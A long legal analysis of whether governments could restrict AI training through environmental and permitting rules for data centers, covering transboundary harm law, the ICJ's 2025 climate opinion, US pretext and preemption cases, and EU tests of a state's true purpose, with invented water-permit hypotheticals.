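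Costa Rica's own complaint, about Nicaragua's dredging of the river, failed because the dredging posed no risk of significant cross-border harm and so did not require a full environmental assessment. Generally, a government must first make a preliminary check for such a risk, and must carry out a full assessment only if it finds one. If the assessment confirms the risk, the government must notify its neighbor and consult it in good faith, where this is needed to decide on preventive measures. A government that checked a planned data center and reasonably found no risk of significant cross-border harm would not have to do a full assessment or notify its neighbor.

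### The Espoo Convention

A treaty signed at Espoo, Finland, in 1991 turns these general duties into a fixed procedure. Its parties include the EU, the UK and most other European countries. According to *The right to have your voice heard and the Espoo Convention*, a guide from UNECE, the UN regional commission that administers the treaty, the treaty normally applies when a project is of a listed type and is likely to cause significant harm across a border. The host country must then notify the other country, let that country's public comment, consult its government and take the results into account, but it may still approve the project.

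The list covers some of the equipment that supplies data centers, but not data centers themselves. It includes power stations with a heat output of 300 MW or more, the same threshold as in the EU's EIA Directive. The turbines at the 100 MW example site would fall just below that. The list also includes projects that pump at least 10 million cubic metres of groundwater a year. With evaporative cooling, the example site would use 1.0 to 1.6 million cubic metres a year at full power. A 1,000 MW campus cooled the same way from its own wells could reach the threshold.

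Two countries can also agree to treat an unlisted project as listed, but the host country can refuse. In practice, the procedure is mostly used for other industries. Ymparisto.fi's *Transboundary environmental impact assessment*, a Finnish government page, gives wind farms, nuclear plants and large pipelines as examples and says the number of cases is growing.

The convention has little effect in North America. The United States signed but never ratified it. Canada ratified it with an exception for projects outside federal jurisdiction (Verdragenbank, *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context*). Canadian provinces approve most industrial building, so that exception would cover many data centers.

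### The 2025 climate opinion

Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so a country doesn't need to share a border with a data center to complain about its emissions. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change at the request of the UN General Assembly (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). The opinion is not binding, but the law firm Slaughter and May expects it to be particularly influential because all fifteen judges adopted it (*ICJ advisory opinion on States’ climate-related obligations*).

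The International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent harm extends to the climate, rejecting some governments' argument that it covers only direct damage from one country to another. The court set a "stringent" standard of due diligence that depends on what each state is capable of. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, summarizes the result as a duty on states to do their utmost to limit climate change.

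The Court also addressed the objection that companies, not governments, emit most greenhouse gases. It held that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate those companies. If a developer burned gas to power a training cluster, the host government might break international law by failing to take reasonable measures to limit the emissions, though the emissions themselves would not be a breach.

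States may assess greenhouse gas emissions through general procedures that cover many activities at once. The Court added that they should also assess individual projects whose contribution is "particularly significant", but it gave no figure. A government could reasonably apply that standard to a very large gas-powered campus but not to a 100 MW site.

The United States, which hosts most of the largest AI data centers, left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. According to the opinion, a state outside one of the climate treaties must prove that its policies meet its duties under customary international law, unless it cooperates as a member would. But the Court can decide a dispute only if both states accept its authority, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s.

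### How much does a training run emit?

The world emits roughly 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels, so the example run's 86,000 tonnes would equal about 70 seconds of those emissions. The table applies the same emission rate, 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, to larger consumers.

| Consumer | Electricity | Carbon dioxide | Share of a year's world emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example run, 90 days | 216 GWh | 86,000 tonnes | 0.0002% |
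| Example site, full year | 876 GWh | 350,000 tonnes | 0.0009% |
| 1,000 MW campus, full year | 8,760 GWh | 3.5 million tonnes | 0.009% |
| All data centers, average year since 2020 | about 340,000 GWh | 136 million tonnes | 0.4% |

The last row is a rough estimate derived from the IEA's figures for 2020 to early 2025, and current consumption is higher.

A government that wanted to limit training could argue that these shares are small only because the problem has so many sources. No single airport or steelworks measurably changes the climate either, and the duty would mean nothing if states could ignore every small source. The Court accepted much of this argument. It held that activities that are insignificant on their own can still fall under the duty because of their combined effects, which states must consider.

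Under this reasoning, a state must control its total emissions but doesn't have to stop any particular source. A government could leave its data centers alone and close coal plants instead. The Court also said a state probably meets most of its customary duties if it fully complies with the climate treaties in good faith. Even if a government had to act on data centers, it could require cleaner electricity. A training run powered by a nuclear plant would cause almost none of the 86,000 tonnes and produce the same model.

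A country that sought compensation for climate damage would also have to show a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the other state's failure to act and its own loss. The Court thought this possible but harder than for local pollution. A claim based on emissions equal to 70 seconds of the world's total would have almost no chance of success.

### Where precaution enters

People who worry about AI often argue that governments should act before they are certain of the danger, and international environmental law has a similar principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation. In 2025 the Court treated this precautionary approach as part of due diligence, so a state that disregards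 plausible signs of a risk may be breaking the law.

The precautionary principle lowers the certainty a government needs before it acts against environmental harm. For example, a government could restrict a data center's discharge of warm water before biologists had proved that it would kill fish. The principle's effect is limited even for environmental harm. In the *Pulp Mills* case, the judges refused to make Uruguay prove that its mill was safe. The principle doesn't cover uncertainty about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because that harm isn't environmental.

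The International Court of Justice has described the environment broadly, but applying that description to a model's behavior would be a long step. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court said the environment represents "the living space, the quality of life and the very health of human beings". A lawyer might argue that this covers an AI catastrophe, which could threaten all of these, but the judges were discussing weapons that would physically destroy people's surroundings.

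An older and broader rule fits AI better. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the Court held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters that killed dozens of sailors. It said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. A government might violate this rule if it knowingly let an AI system on its territory break into another country's computers. The claim would depend on the attack and on what the government knew, so the data center's footprint would be irrelevant.

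### Which disputes could arise

Water is the most plausible source of conflict, particularly where two countries share a small river or an aquifer. With evaporative cooling, the example site would consume 30 to 50 litres a second, at most 0.5% of a river that carries 10 cubic metres a second. A neighboring country would struggle to call that significant except in a drought. Aquifers are more vulnerable because they can take decades or longer to refill. El Paso, where Meta is building its 1,000 MW site, shares an aquifer with Ciudad Juárez in Mexico, and no treaty divides that water between the two countries. If the site drew heavily on the aquifer, Mexico would have to rely on the general duty to prevent harm. Meta could avoid the dispute by using dry cooling.

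Air pollution from gas turbines near a border would raise the same issue as the Trail smelter, on a much smaller scale. The smelter emitted hundreds of tons of sulphur a day, while the example site's turbines might emit 340 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The affected country would probably need to show that its air was already close to a legal limit. Under a 1991 agreement, Canada and the United States are to notify each other of significant new sources of air pollution within 100 km of their border, so a large gas-powered data center near Detroit or Buffalo could lead to formal talks.

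Ireland and Northern Ireland share one wholesale electricity market, so data centers around Dublin can affect prices and supply in Belfast. But higher bills and tighter supply are not environmental damage, and a complaint about them would come under the market's own rules. If a data center caused a power station across the border to burn more gas, the government there could regulate the power station itself.

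A successful complaint would probably get the neighboring country better information about the site, or a change to its cooling or turbines. A government that complained mainly to slow another country's AI development could face questions about its good faith. China shares no river, aquifer or grid with the United States, so it would have only the climate argument if it wanted to use environmental law against American training runs.

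## What do US courts do when the stated reason for a rule is not the real one?

US courts have no general rule against hidden motives. How far a judge looks behind the stated reason for a decision depends on who made the decision. Congress can usually act for any reason. A federal agency must give reasons that its statute allows and the evidence supports, and courts occasionally reject a stated reason as a pretext that hides the real one. State legislatures are nearly as free as Congress, except on subjects that Congress has reserved for the federal government. Local boards can do only what state law allows, however good their reasons.

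In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a man who had burned his draft card argued that Congress had banned burning draft cards to silence protest against the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court said it would not strike down an otherwise valid law because of an alleged improper motive. By that rule, a court would not overturn S. 4214, the Senate bill to pause data-center building, merely because its findings are mostly about AI.

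### Federal agencies must explain themselves

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a court must set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal car-safety agency had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, reasoning that most carmakers would choose automatic belts and that drivers would detach them. The Supreme Court ruled the decision arbitrary, mainly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags in all new cars.

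According to the opinion, an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence or makes no sense. Judges look only at the reasons the agency gave when it acted, so its lawyers can't supply better ones later.

These rules let courts reject many disguised decisions without examining motive. Suppose EPA refused an air permit for a training cluster's gas turbines because officials feared the AI model, but cited nitrogen oxide emissions as the reason. If air-quality modeling showed that the air would stay within the legal standards, the evidence would contradict that explanation. The officials' real motive would matter only if the evidence supported the emissions reason.

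#### The census question

The Supreme Court looked into whether an adequate stated reason was the real one in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had announced in March 2018 that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt* reports that government experts expected the question to lead many immigrants to avoid the census, leaving about 6.5 million people uncounted. The count determines how many House seats each state gets and where hundreds of billions of dollars of federal money go.

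The Supreme Court found that the Constitution and the Census Act allowed a citizenship question on the census, and that the evidence before Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross supported his choice to add one. But Chief Justice Roberts and four other justices sent the decision back to Ross because they didn't believe his explanation for it. The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold* (2019) quotes Roberts as saying that agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions", and that judicial review would be an empty ritual if courts accepted "contrived" ones.

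The challengers had an unusual amount of evidence. In a memo he added to the official record after the lawsuits began, Ross disclosed that he had started considering the question in early 2017 and had asked the Justice Department whether it would request the data. The government then agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of documents, which showed that his staff had tried to get other agencies to make the request before they persuaded the Justice Department to do it. Steptoe's *Supreme Court Agrees with Judge Furman that Census Citizenship Question Was Added* quotes the central finding, that the evidence "tells a story that does not match the explanation the Secretary gave".

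Courts will seldom be able to find that an agency's stated reason was not the real one. Judges normally see only the documents the agency put in its record, and they may inquire into officials' thinking only after "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". Chief Justice Roberts also wrote that a court can't reject a stated reason just because the agency had other reasons it didn't mention, since officials routinely weigh politics, foreign relations and national security without saying so. A federal agency with good grounds to refuse a permit over water use would therefore be safe even if its officials were also glad to slow AI. The explanation for the census citizenship question failed because the stated reason, enforcing the Voting Rights Act, seemed to have had almost nothing to do with the decision.

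Four justices would not have set aside the decision for pretext at all. Justice Thomas wrote that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. According to Ballotpedia's *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the dissenters thought the ruling would newly allow people to challenge agencies on pretext alone. Justice Alito argued that judges had no authority to ask whether Ross's reasons were his "real reasons".

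The ruling left Ross free to try again with an honest explanation, but the census forms had to go to the printer, and the administration gave up two weeks later. Delay could also hurt a developer that needed a site for a particular training run, because it might win its case only after the run had lost its value.

### The halts to offshore wind

Opponents of a federal decision rarely need to prove pretext, because a court can block a decision that is poorly explained. In August 2025 the Interior Department ordered the Danish company Ørsted to stop building Revolution Wind, a wind farm off Rhode Island that was about 80% complete. The order cited national security without saying what the danger was. A month later Royce Lamberth, a federal judge in Washington, let work resume because he thought the company would probably show that the order was arbitrary.

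In December 2025, Judge Patti Saris in Boston struck down a freeze on federal approvals of wind projects, which President Trump had ordered on his first day in office. A group of states led by New York had sued. The agencies gave no real explanation for the freeze beyond the president's instruction, and Saris held that this wasn't enough.

Two weeks later the Interior Department suspended all five large wind farms under construction off the East Coast, citing classified findings about national security risks such as radar interference. By early February 2026 federal judges had let construction resume on all five. In the case of Vineyard Wind, a project off Massachusetts, the judge observed that the government let finished turbines keep running but barred the company from completing the others, which made little sense if running turbines were the danger. The judges based their rulings on flaws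 like this in the government's explanation, not on a finding that Trump's well-known dislike of wind power was the true reason.

The judges also acted quickly, and work on the first of the five projects could resume three weeks after the suspension. If a federal agency halted a 90-day training run on day 30 with an equally weak explanation, the developer might be training again by about day 50. The developer would also lose less than a wind company, because a training run can restart from its last saved copy, while a wind company may have to wait months for a specialized ship.

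### Large new powers in old statutes

A federal agency that openly declared an AI safety purpose would avoid the pretext problem but face the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic or political significance. Courts are especially suspicious when the agency finds that power in an old statute it has never used that way.

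During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, barred landlords in most of the country from evicting tenants who couldn't pay. It relied on a 1944 law that allows measures to prevent the spread of disease and gives examples such as fumigation and pest extermination. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Supreme Court let a ruling against the ban take effect, reasoning that Congress would have spoken clearly if it had meant to grant so much power.

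The Court applied the same idea to environmental regulation in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). EPA's 2015 Clean Power Plan would have made the power industry shift from coal toward gas, wind and solar. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to base its limits on the "best system of emission reduction", which the agency had nearly always taken to mean cleaner equipment or practices at each plant. The Court held 6–3 that this phrase didn't clearly authorize EPA to reorganize the country's electricity supply.

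Both agencies gave their real reasons. The health agency wanted to slow the virus, and EPA wanted to cut emissions. An honest purpose doesn't help, because the doctrine concerns the size and novelty of the power an agency claims. An EPA rule that capped the electricity of each training run would be easy to challenge under the doctrine, because the agency has regulated smoke from power plants for decades but has never regulated computation. Enforcing the ordinary permit requirement against one site's turbines, as the NAACP wants at Southaven, would not raise the issue because it involves no new power.

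How the Supreme Court will use the major questions doctrine is still unsettled. In February 2026 it struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under a 1977 emergency law, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. The other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation.

### Three nuclear cases

The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply to states. When a state law's stated purpose isn't the real one, challengers usually argue that federal law overrides it, which lawyers call preemption. Sometimes Congress takes over a whole subject, and then a state can't regulate it even where state and federal rules wouldn't conflict. Nuclear safety is the standard example. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the federal government decides whether a reactor is safe, while states decide whether they need the electricity and what it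 should cost. A state that opposes a reactor because it fears radiation therefore has a strong incentive to give an economic reason instead.

#### California's pause on new reactors

A 1976 California law barred the state from approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. Two utilities sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983).

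Justice White accepted the utilities' main legal point. A state moratorium "grounded in safety concerns" would be invalid, because the NRC had already decided that building could continue safely. The case therefore depended on the state's reason, which California said was economic. Without a place to send used fuel, plants would run out of storage space, and utilities might have to pay unpredictable sums or shut their reactors down. A state legislative committee had called the problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related".

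The utilities argued that the state's economic reason was a cover for safety concerns. They noted that the law had grown out of Proposition 15, a ballot measure that was openly about safety, and that California already had a commission to judge whether a plant made economic sense. White answered that voters had rejected Proposition 15, so its safety aims couldn't be attributed to the law that passed, and that a legislature may settle an economic question for all plants at once.

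He also gave two reasons for not searching further for California's "true motive". Legislators vote for the same law for different reasons. The search would also be pointless, because the state could still stop every new plant by finding, one case at a time, that it didn't need the power. If states abused that authority, Congress could take it away. Tarlock (1983), a law professor, approved of the result but criticized the Court for giving so little guidance on preemption.

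#### Vermont's attempt to close a reactor

Thirty years later, Vermont tried the same approach and lost. The Vermont Yankee nuclear plant had a federal license until March 2012. In 2005 and 2006 the legislature passed Acts 74 and 160, which barred the plant from storing new waste or operating after that date without the legislature's approval. The NRC renewed the license for 20 years in 2011, but the state senate never gave its approval. The plant's owner, Entergy, sued. In *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin* (2013), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held that federal law preempted both acts.

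Vermont gave two reasons that had nothing to do with radiation: it wanted a more diverse and renewable power supply, and it wanted cheaper power. The judges tested both against how the electricity market worked. In the 1970s, Californian households had to buy from their local utility, so they paid for a reactor's unexpected costs. Vermont Yankee sold on the open wholesale market and supplied about a third of the state's electricity. Vermont's utilities could buy from someone else if the plant's power became expensive, and the state could already order them to buy renewable power, so closing the plant would have achieved neither goal.

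The legislative record was worse for the state. When told that the state couldn't regulate radiation safety, the chair of a senate committee replied, "Okay, let's find another word for safety." Another legislator explained that members "carefully don't use that word here". The trial judge listened to hours of audiotape and found references to radiation risk "almost too numerous to count". The state had put its safety requirements, such as the spacing of waste casks, into side agreements in which Entergy promised not to claim preemption. The acts also moved the decision from a state board, whose rulings Entergy could appeal, to the legislature, whose failure to vote would leave nothing to appeal.

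Vermont asked the court to accept any plausible reason for its law. The judges refused, because a state could then escape federal law by stating a suitable purpose in a committee report. They accepted that many legislators also had legitimate concerns, and declined to say how much concern about safety is too much, since this record would have failed "any conceivable standard". Judge Susan Carney wrote separately that she was reluctant about the result, according to The Commons' *State does not have authority to shut down Vermont Yankee*. Two weeks after winning, Entergy announced that it would close the plant for economic reasons.

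California's reason survived because it fitted the facts and because its law left the safety judgment to the federal government. The pause would end once Washington approved a disposal method, whatever California thought of it. By contrast, Vermont kept the final decision over a plant that was already running. A state that pauses data centers to save water would be in a stronger position if the pause actually saved water and ended when the supply improved.

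#### Virginia's ban on uranium mining

Virginia bans uranium mining. A company that owned a deposit near Coles Hill wanted to mine the ore, mill it on site and store the radioactive waste nearby. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates milling and storage but not mining on private land. The company argued that Virginia was really worried about the two activities reserved for the NRC and had banned mining to prevent them. Regulating a data center to control the AI model trained inside it would have the same structure.

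The company lost 6–3 at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), but the six justices in the majority disagreed about the role of motive. Justice Gorsuch, writing for three of them, said that preemption generally depends on "what the State did, not why it did it". He warned that if judges regularly searched for hidden purposes, lawmakers would debate less openly, lawyers would question them under oath, and a court might uphold a law in one state and strike down an identical law in another. He treated the California case as an exception for laws that come close to a core federal power, such as control over reactor construction.

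Justice Ginsburg and two colleagues thought most of that discussion unnecessary because the federal statute didn't cover mining on private land, so Virginia could ban it for any reason. In dissent, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the real question was whether a state may regulate something it controls as an indirect way of regulating something it doesn't. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2019) quotes his complaint that Gorsuch had set out "to defeat an argument that no one made". Hammond (2019), in *Virginia's Moratorium on Uranium Mining Is Not Pre-empted*, concluded that the case left the role of a legislature's purpose unclear.

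| State | What the law did | Reason | Did federal nuclear law govern the safety of the activity? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Paused new reactors until Washington approved a disposal method | Cost and reliability | Yes | Upheld, 1983 |
| Vermont | Made a running reactor depend on the legislature's consent after 2012 | Cost and diverse supply, which the court disbelieved | Yes | Struck down, 2013 |
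| Virginia | Banned uranium mining | Radiation safety, which the justices assumed for the sake of argument | No | Upheld, 2019 |

The Congressional Research Service's *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power* (2011) explains that federal law overrides a state law with a "direct and substantial" effect on the safety of building or running a reactor, even if the state passed the law for a reason other than safety.

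### Is there a federal AI safety law to play the same role?

As of December 2026, AI has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. Congress has not created a regulator that licenses frontier models, and no federal statute reserves AI safety for the federal government. A state that restricted data centers because it feared AI would therefore be in Virginia's position. Its reason wouldn't matter, so it wouldn't need to hide it behind euphemisms as Vermont did. California already regulates frontier AI openly, under a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

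President Trump's executive order of December 2025 opposes state AI laws, but a president can't override a state law on his own authority. A federal agency can do so only with power that Congress has given it. The major questions doctrine makes it hard for agencies to find that power in old statutes, which helps protect state laws.

The Constitution also bars a state from favoring its own businesses over those of other states, but a pause that treats every developer alike doesn't do that. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. Under *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a court will uphold an ordinary economic rule if it can imagine any legitimate reason for it, whether or not that was the real reason. Judges look more closely when officials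 may have acted against someone because of race, religion or speech.

A state's motive could become decisive if Congress passed a law that reserved AI safety for the federal government. Even if that law spared state laws on data-center infrastructure, as the executive order proposed, courts would have to decide whether a water rule aimed at AI was an infrastructure law or an AI safety law in disguise. Much would depend on the federal law's wording. The Atomic Energy Act preserves state rules made "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards", and both Gorsuch and Ginsburg accepted that those words can justify an inquiry into purpose. If Congress listed the forbidden kinds of rule without mentioning purpose, Gorsuch's approach would favor the state. Ginsburg and Breyer have since left the Court, so the 2019 votes are an uncertain guide.

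States would also have written their records before the new law existed. A legislature that spent 2026 explaining how a pause on data centers would slow dangerous AI could hardly claim a year later that its only concern was water.

### Conditions on local permits

A city that can't refuse a data center might try to attach conditions to its permit. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the owners of a beachfront lot wanted to replace a bungalow with a larger house. The commission said the house would block the view of the ocean from the road, and approved it on condition that the owners let the public walk along their part of the beach. The Supreme Court held that the condition had nothing to do with that harm, since letting people walk along the beach does not help anyone on the road see the water. Without an "essential nexus" between the condition and the harm, the commission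 was taking property without paying for it.

*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added that the demand must be roughly proportional to the harm the project will cause. *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) extended both rules to demands for money, and to cases where the agency refuses the permit because the owner won't agree. In *Koontz*, a Florida water authority had asked a landowner to pay for work on public wetlands miles from his property.

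In these cases, courts test motive indirectly, by asking whether the condition serves the purpose that would have justified refusing the permit. A city could make a data center pay for the water main it needs, but it couldn't make the developer fund AI safety research to get a zoning permit, because the research wouldn't reduce noise or water use. Governor Hochul's suggestion of $1 million per megawatt for New York's host communities would be easier to defend, but the state would need evidence that a 100 MW site does roughly $100 million in harm.

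The *Nollan* test covers only demands for land or money. A condition banning training runs above a certain size would demand neither, so a developer would argue instead that the city had no power to impose it. That argument succeeded against a much milder condition in St. Louis in November 2026.

TerraWatt wants to build a $3.1 billion, 120 MW data center in an old department-store warehouse. The city's Board of Adjustment, which rules on zoning permits, required the company to supply at least 2.4 MW, or 2% of the site's power, from its own renewable sources. The board also made the project's community benefits agreement subject to a vote of the Board of Aldermen, the city's legislature. TerraWatt called the conditions "practically impossible" on an 11-acre site. KBIA's *Judge throws out some renewable energy requirements* reports that Judge Christopher McGraugh struck down both conditions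 as "illegal and void" because the board's job is to administer policy, not make it.

The board openly wanted cleaner power, and nobody suggested that it had a hidden purpose. It lost because someone else had the authority to make that choice. A zoning board that tried to limit what a data center's computers could do would be even further outside its authority. The ruling comes from a single trial court, though, and a city council with broad powers under its state's law might be able to impose the same energy condition by ordinance.

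Developers can also challenge a local restriction as irrational. In *As Governments Move to Pause Data Center Development, Legal Challenges Are Likely*, the law firm Vorys expects such claims to be stronger where a restriction owes more to "political pressure" than to planning. But they would rarely succeed, because judges accept almost any conceivable reason for ordinary economic rules.

### A water permit refused to slow AI

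In an invented case, the 100 MW example site asks a state water agency for a permit to pump 3 million litres a day from an aquifer. State law tells the agency to consider the supply, other users and the effect on rivers. The agency refuses. The developer then obtains emails through a public records request in which two senior officials say they want to slow the AI race and that the permit is their best chance to do it.

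The developer would probably sue in state court under the state's administrative procedure law. Most states have such a law, and it usually bans arbitrary decisions, much as the federal law does. The census ruling would not bind the state judge, though the developer would quote it. The outcome would depend mainly on the agency's written decision and the evidence behind it.

If the decision itself mentioned the dangers of AI, the agency would very likely lose. The water law lists what the agency may consider, and AI isn't on the list. Arguing that the danger is real would not help, because the judge would not reach that question.

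The agency would probably win if its scientists had found that the aquifer was falling and it had turned away other large users. The emails would be embarrassing, but they would show only that officials had a second reason for a decision the evidence already supported. A judge might let the developer question the two officials under oath, but the developer would still have to show that the agency had invented the water shortage, which the agency's measurements would contradict.

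The hard case lies between these. Suppose the staff scientists had reported enough water for the site, an official asked them to "look again", and the agency approved a bottling plant of the same size that month. The judge could rule against the agency without mentioning the emails, on the grounds that its explanation contradicted its evidence and it had treated two similar applicants differently. The emails would make that ruling more likely by removing the innocent explanations. An official acts in bad faith by claiming a shortage they know doesn't exist, not merely by wanting to slow AI.

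Federal law would add little to a challenge. No federal AI safety law preempts the refusal, and almost any believable concern about water would be enough to uphold it under the Fourteenth Amendment. The First Amendment could matter if the emails complained about what the company's chatbot says. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court let the gun-rights group pursue a claim that a New York official had pressured insurers to drop it because of its views. Refusing a permit because a model might help someone build a weapon is less obviously an attack on speech, and courts have not settled whether training a model counts as speech. Even in a speech case, the state wins if it proves that it would have refused the permit anyway.

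If the developer won, the judge would normally send the application back to the agency. Other officials could then reconsider it and either refuse again on better evidence or approve it with a limit on pumping in dry months. The developer probably couldn't recover the cost of the delay, because states are generally immune from claims for money in federal court and many limit such claims in their own courts. In the meantime, the developer could switch to dry cooling and drop the application.

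## How do European, British and international courts test a government's true purpose?

Outside the United States, too, a developer who suspects a hidden motive usually does better to challenge the official reason than to try to prove the real one. England is the main exception, because its judges can cancel a decision that an improper purpose materially influenced. EU judges almost never find that an EU institution hid its purpose, but they often reject national rules that don't fit the rules' stated aim. International courts look mostly at how a measure works, though foreign investors have won compensation after officials refused a project for reasons that environmental law didn't allow.

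Suppose the example 100 MW AI training site, a cloud data center of the same size, and a paper mill each pump 3 million litres a day from the same shrinking aquifer. The government limits AI data centers to 1 million litres a day and says it wants to protect the aquifer, but some officials also hope to slow AI training. The limit saves 2 million litres a day, while applying it to all three sites would save 6 million.

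### Misuse of powers by the EU institutions

Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), the EU's Court of Justice can annul an act of an EU institution for lack of competence, breach of an essential procedure, breach of the treaties or the rules made under them, or misuse of powers, which is the only ground that concerns purpose.

The usual test comes from the European Court of Justice's 1990 judgment in *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (*Fedesa*). In 1988 the Council banned five hormones in livestock farming. It said that different national rules on hormones distorted trade and that consumers were anxious about their meat. Drug makers and their trade associations argued that the Council really wanted to shrink Europe's beef surplus, and that it could do so only under another treaty article, which required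 every government to agree.

The Court held that a decision is a misuse of powers only if "objective, relevant and consistent factors" show that its exclusive or main purpose was something other than the stated one, or was to evade a procedure the treaty prescribed. The companies' documents showed that the Council had considered the surplus, but that did not make cutting it the main purpose. The Court added that cutting surpluses was a proper aim of farm policy. The Council did not have to mention the surplus in its reasons, since an institution needs to state only its genuine or main grounds.

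Companies rarely get an EU measure annulled on the ground that its true purpose was improper. Many people shape a law, so a few revealing documents can't establish the main purpose of the whole institution, and the treaties define most EU policies so broadly that a second aim often falls within them. The best-known successes are small personnel disputes. In *Giuffrida v Council* (1976), the Court annulled an appointment because the Council had held the competition for the post solely to promote one official.

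A claim that the EU used the wrong legal basis has better prospects, because it depends on what a law does. In 1998 the EU banned nearly all tobacco advertising under its power to improve the internal market, although the treaty didn't let it harmonize national health laws. Germany sued, and the Court annulled the ban in 2000, pointing out that banning tobacco advertisements on ashtrays, parasols and cinema screens did nothing to help trade. It also said that health could lawfully be a decisive factor in an internal-market law, as long as the law actually improved the market.

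If the EU itself passed the water limit, the owner of the AI site would almost certainly lose a misuse claim, because the limit does save water and the owner would have to show that regulating AI was its main purpose. The limit's legal basis could cause more trouble, because Article 192 TFEU requires every government in the Council to agree to environmental measures that affect the quantity of available water. If the Council passed the limit by majority vote as an energy-efficiency measure, any outvoted government could ask the Court to annul it.

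The owner could also argue that the EU must treat similar cases alike. The steelmaker Arcelor made this argument when the EU required steelworks to buy emission allowances but left out chemical and aluminium plants. In 2008 the Court let the EU begin with some industries and add others later, partly because aluminium plants emitted far less than steelworks. The cloud data center uses the same amount of water as the AI site, so the EU would need another explanation, such as faster growth in AI sites. The Court would probably accept a reasonable one. In *Fedesa* it said it would overturn a farm-policy measure as disproportionate only if the measure was "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim, and it gives the EU legislature similar latitude in other complex fields.

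A company normally can't challenge an EU law directly and has to persuade a national court to refer the case, as the drug makers did in England. The Court of Justice decided their case, *Fedesa*, two years after receiving it.

### National rules must be consistent

The Court is much stricter with member states that restrict trade or stop companies from setting up. A state may do this for a good reason, such as public health or the environment, but the restriction must be suitable for that purpose and go no further than necessary. A rule is suitable only if it pursues its aim "in a consistent and systematic manner".

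In *Hartlauer Handelsgesellschaft mbH v Wiener Landesregierung* (2009), the European Court of Justice considered Austria's refusal to let Hartlauer, a German company, open dental clinics in Vienna and in Wels, in Upper Austria. Austria allowed a new clinic only where there was a need for one, and both provinces said existing dentists were enough. The Court accepted Austria's stated aims of keeping good dental care available everywhere and protecting the finances of its health insurance system.

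But Austria had no such rule for group practices, in which dentists work together as partners, however large the practice was. Many patients wouldn't notice the difference between a clinic and a group practice, and the two could have the same effect on other dentists and on insurance costs. Austria couldn't explain why only clinics needed permission, so the rule failed. The Court also objected to how officials measured need. Vienna compared the number of residents with the number of dentists but had never published the ratio it required. Upper Austria asked local dentists, who would be competing with the new clinic, how long their patients had to wait.

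The obvious suspicion was that Austria wanted to protect established dentists from competition. The judges could rule against Austria without saying so, and Hartlauer didn't need internal documents to win. Hartlauer's motives didn't matter either. Austria complained that an Austrian company had created Hartlauer, its German subsidiary, only to bring the case under EU law, but the Court still answered the questions referred to it.

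The hypothetical water limit would likely fail this test. The government could probably justify exempting the paper mill, which may return much of its water to a river after treatment and may be unable to use less without cutting production. But it would struggle to justify exempting the cloud data center, which evaporates as much water from the same aquifer as the AI training data center and could switch to dry cooling just as easily. The two data centers differ only in what their computers do, which has nothing to do with water.

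If the government lost, it could extend the limit to the cloud data center, which would leave the AI site no better off. The consistency test can therefore force a government to give up a rule aimed only at AI, but a water limit on every large data center could pass the test and would still affect AI training.

A government's real aim can still matter, because the same rule may be consistent with one aim and not with another. In *Petersen*, the European Court of Justice (2010) considered a German rule that barred dentists over 68 from treating patients in the public insurance system. If Germany wanted to protect patients from older dentists' declining skills, the rule was inconsistent, because dentists outside that system could practise at any age. If it wanted to make room for younger dentists, the rule might be lawful. The Court told the German judges to find out why Germany was keeping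 the rule.

If the government admitted that its water limit was really about AI, it could explain why the limit spares the cloud data center. But the limit would be a poor way to make AI safer, because the owner could install dry cooling and train the same model. The EU's AI Act would also be an obstacle. Its preamble says that the Act prevents member states from restricting the development of AI systems unless the Act allows it, and the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. American states face a smaller obstacle because Congress has passed no comparable law.

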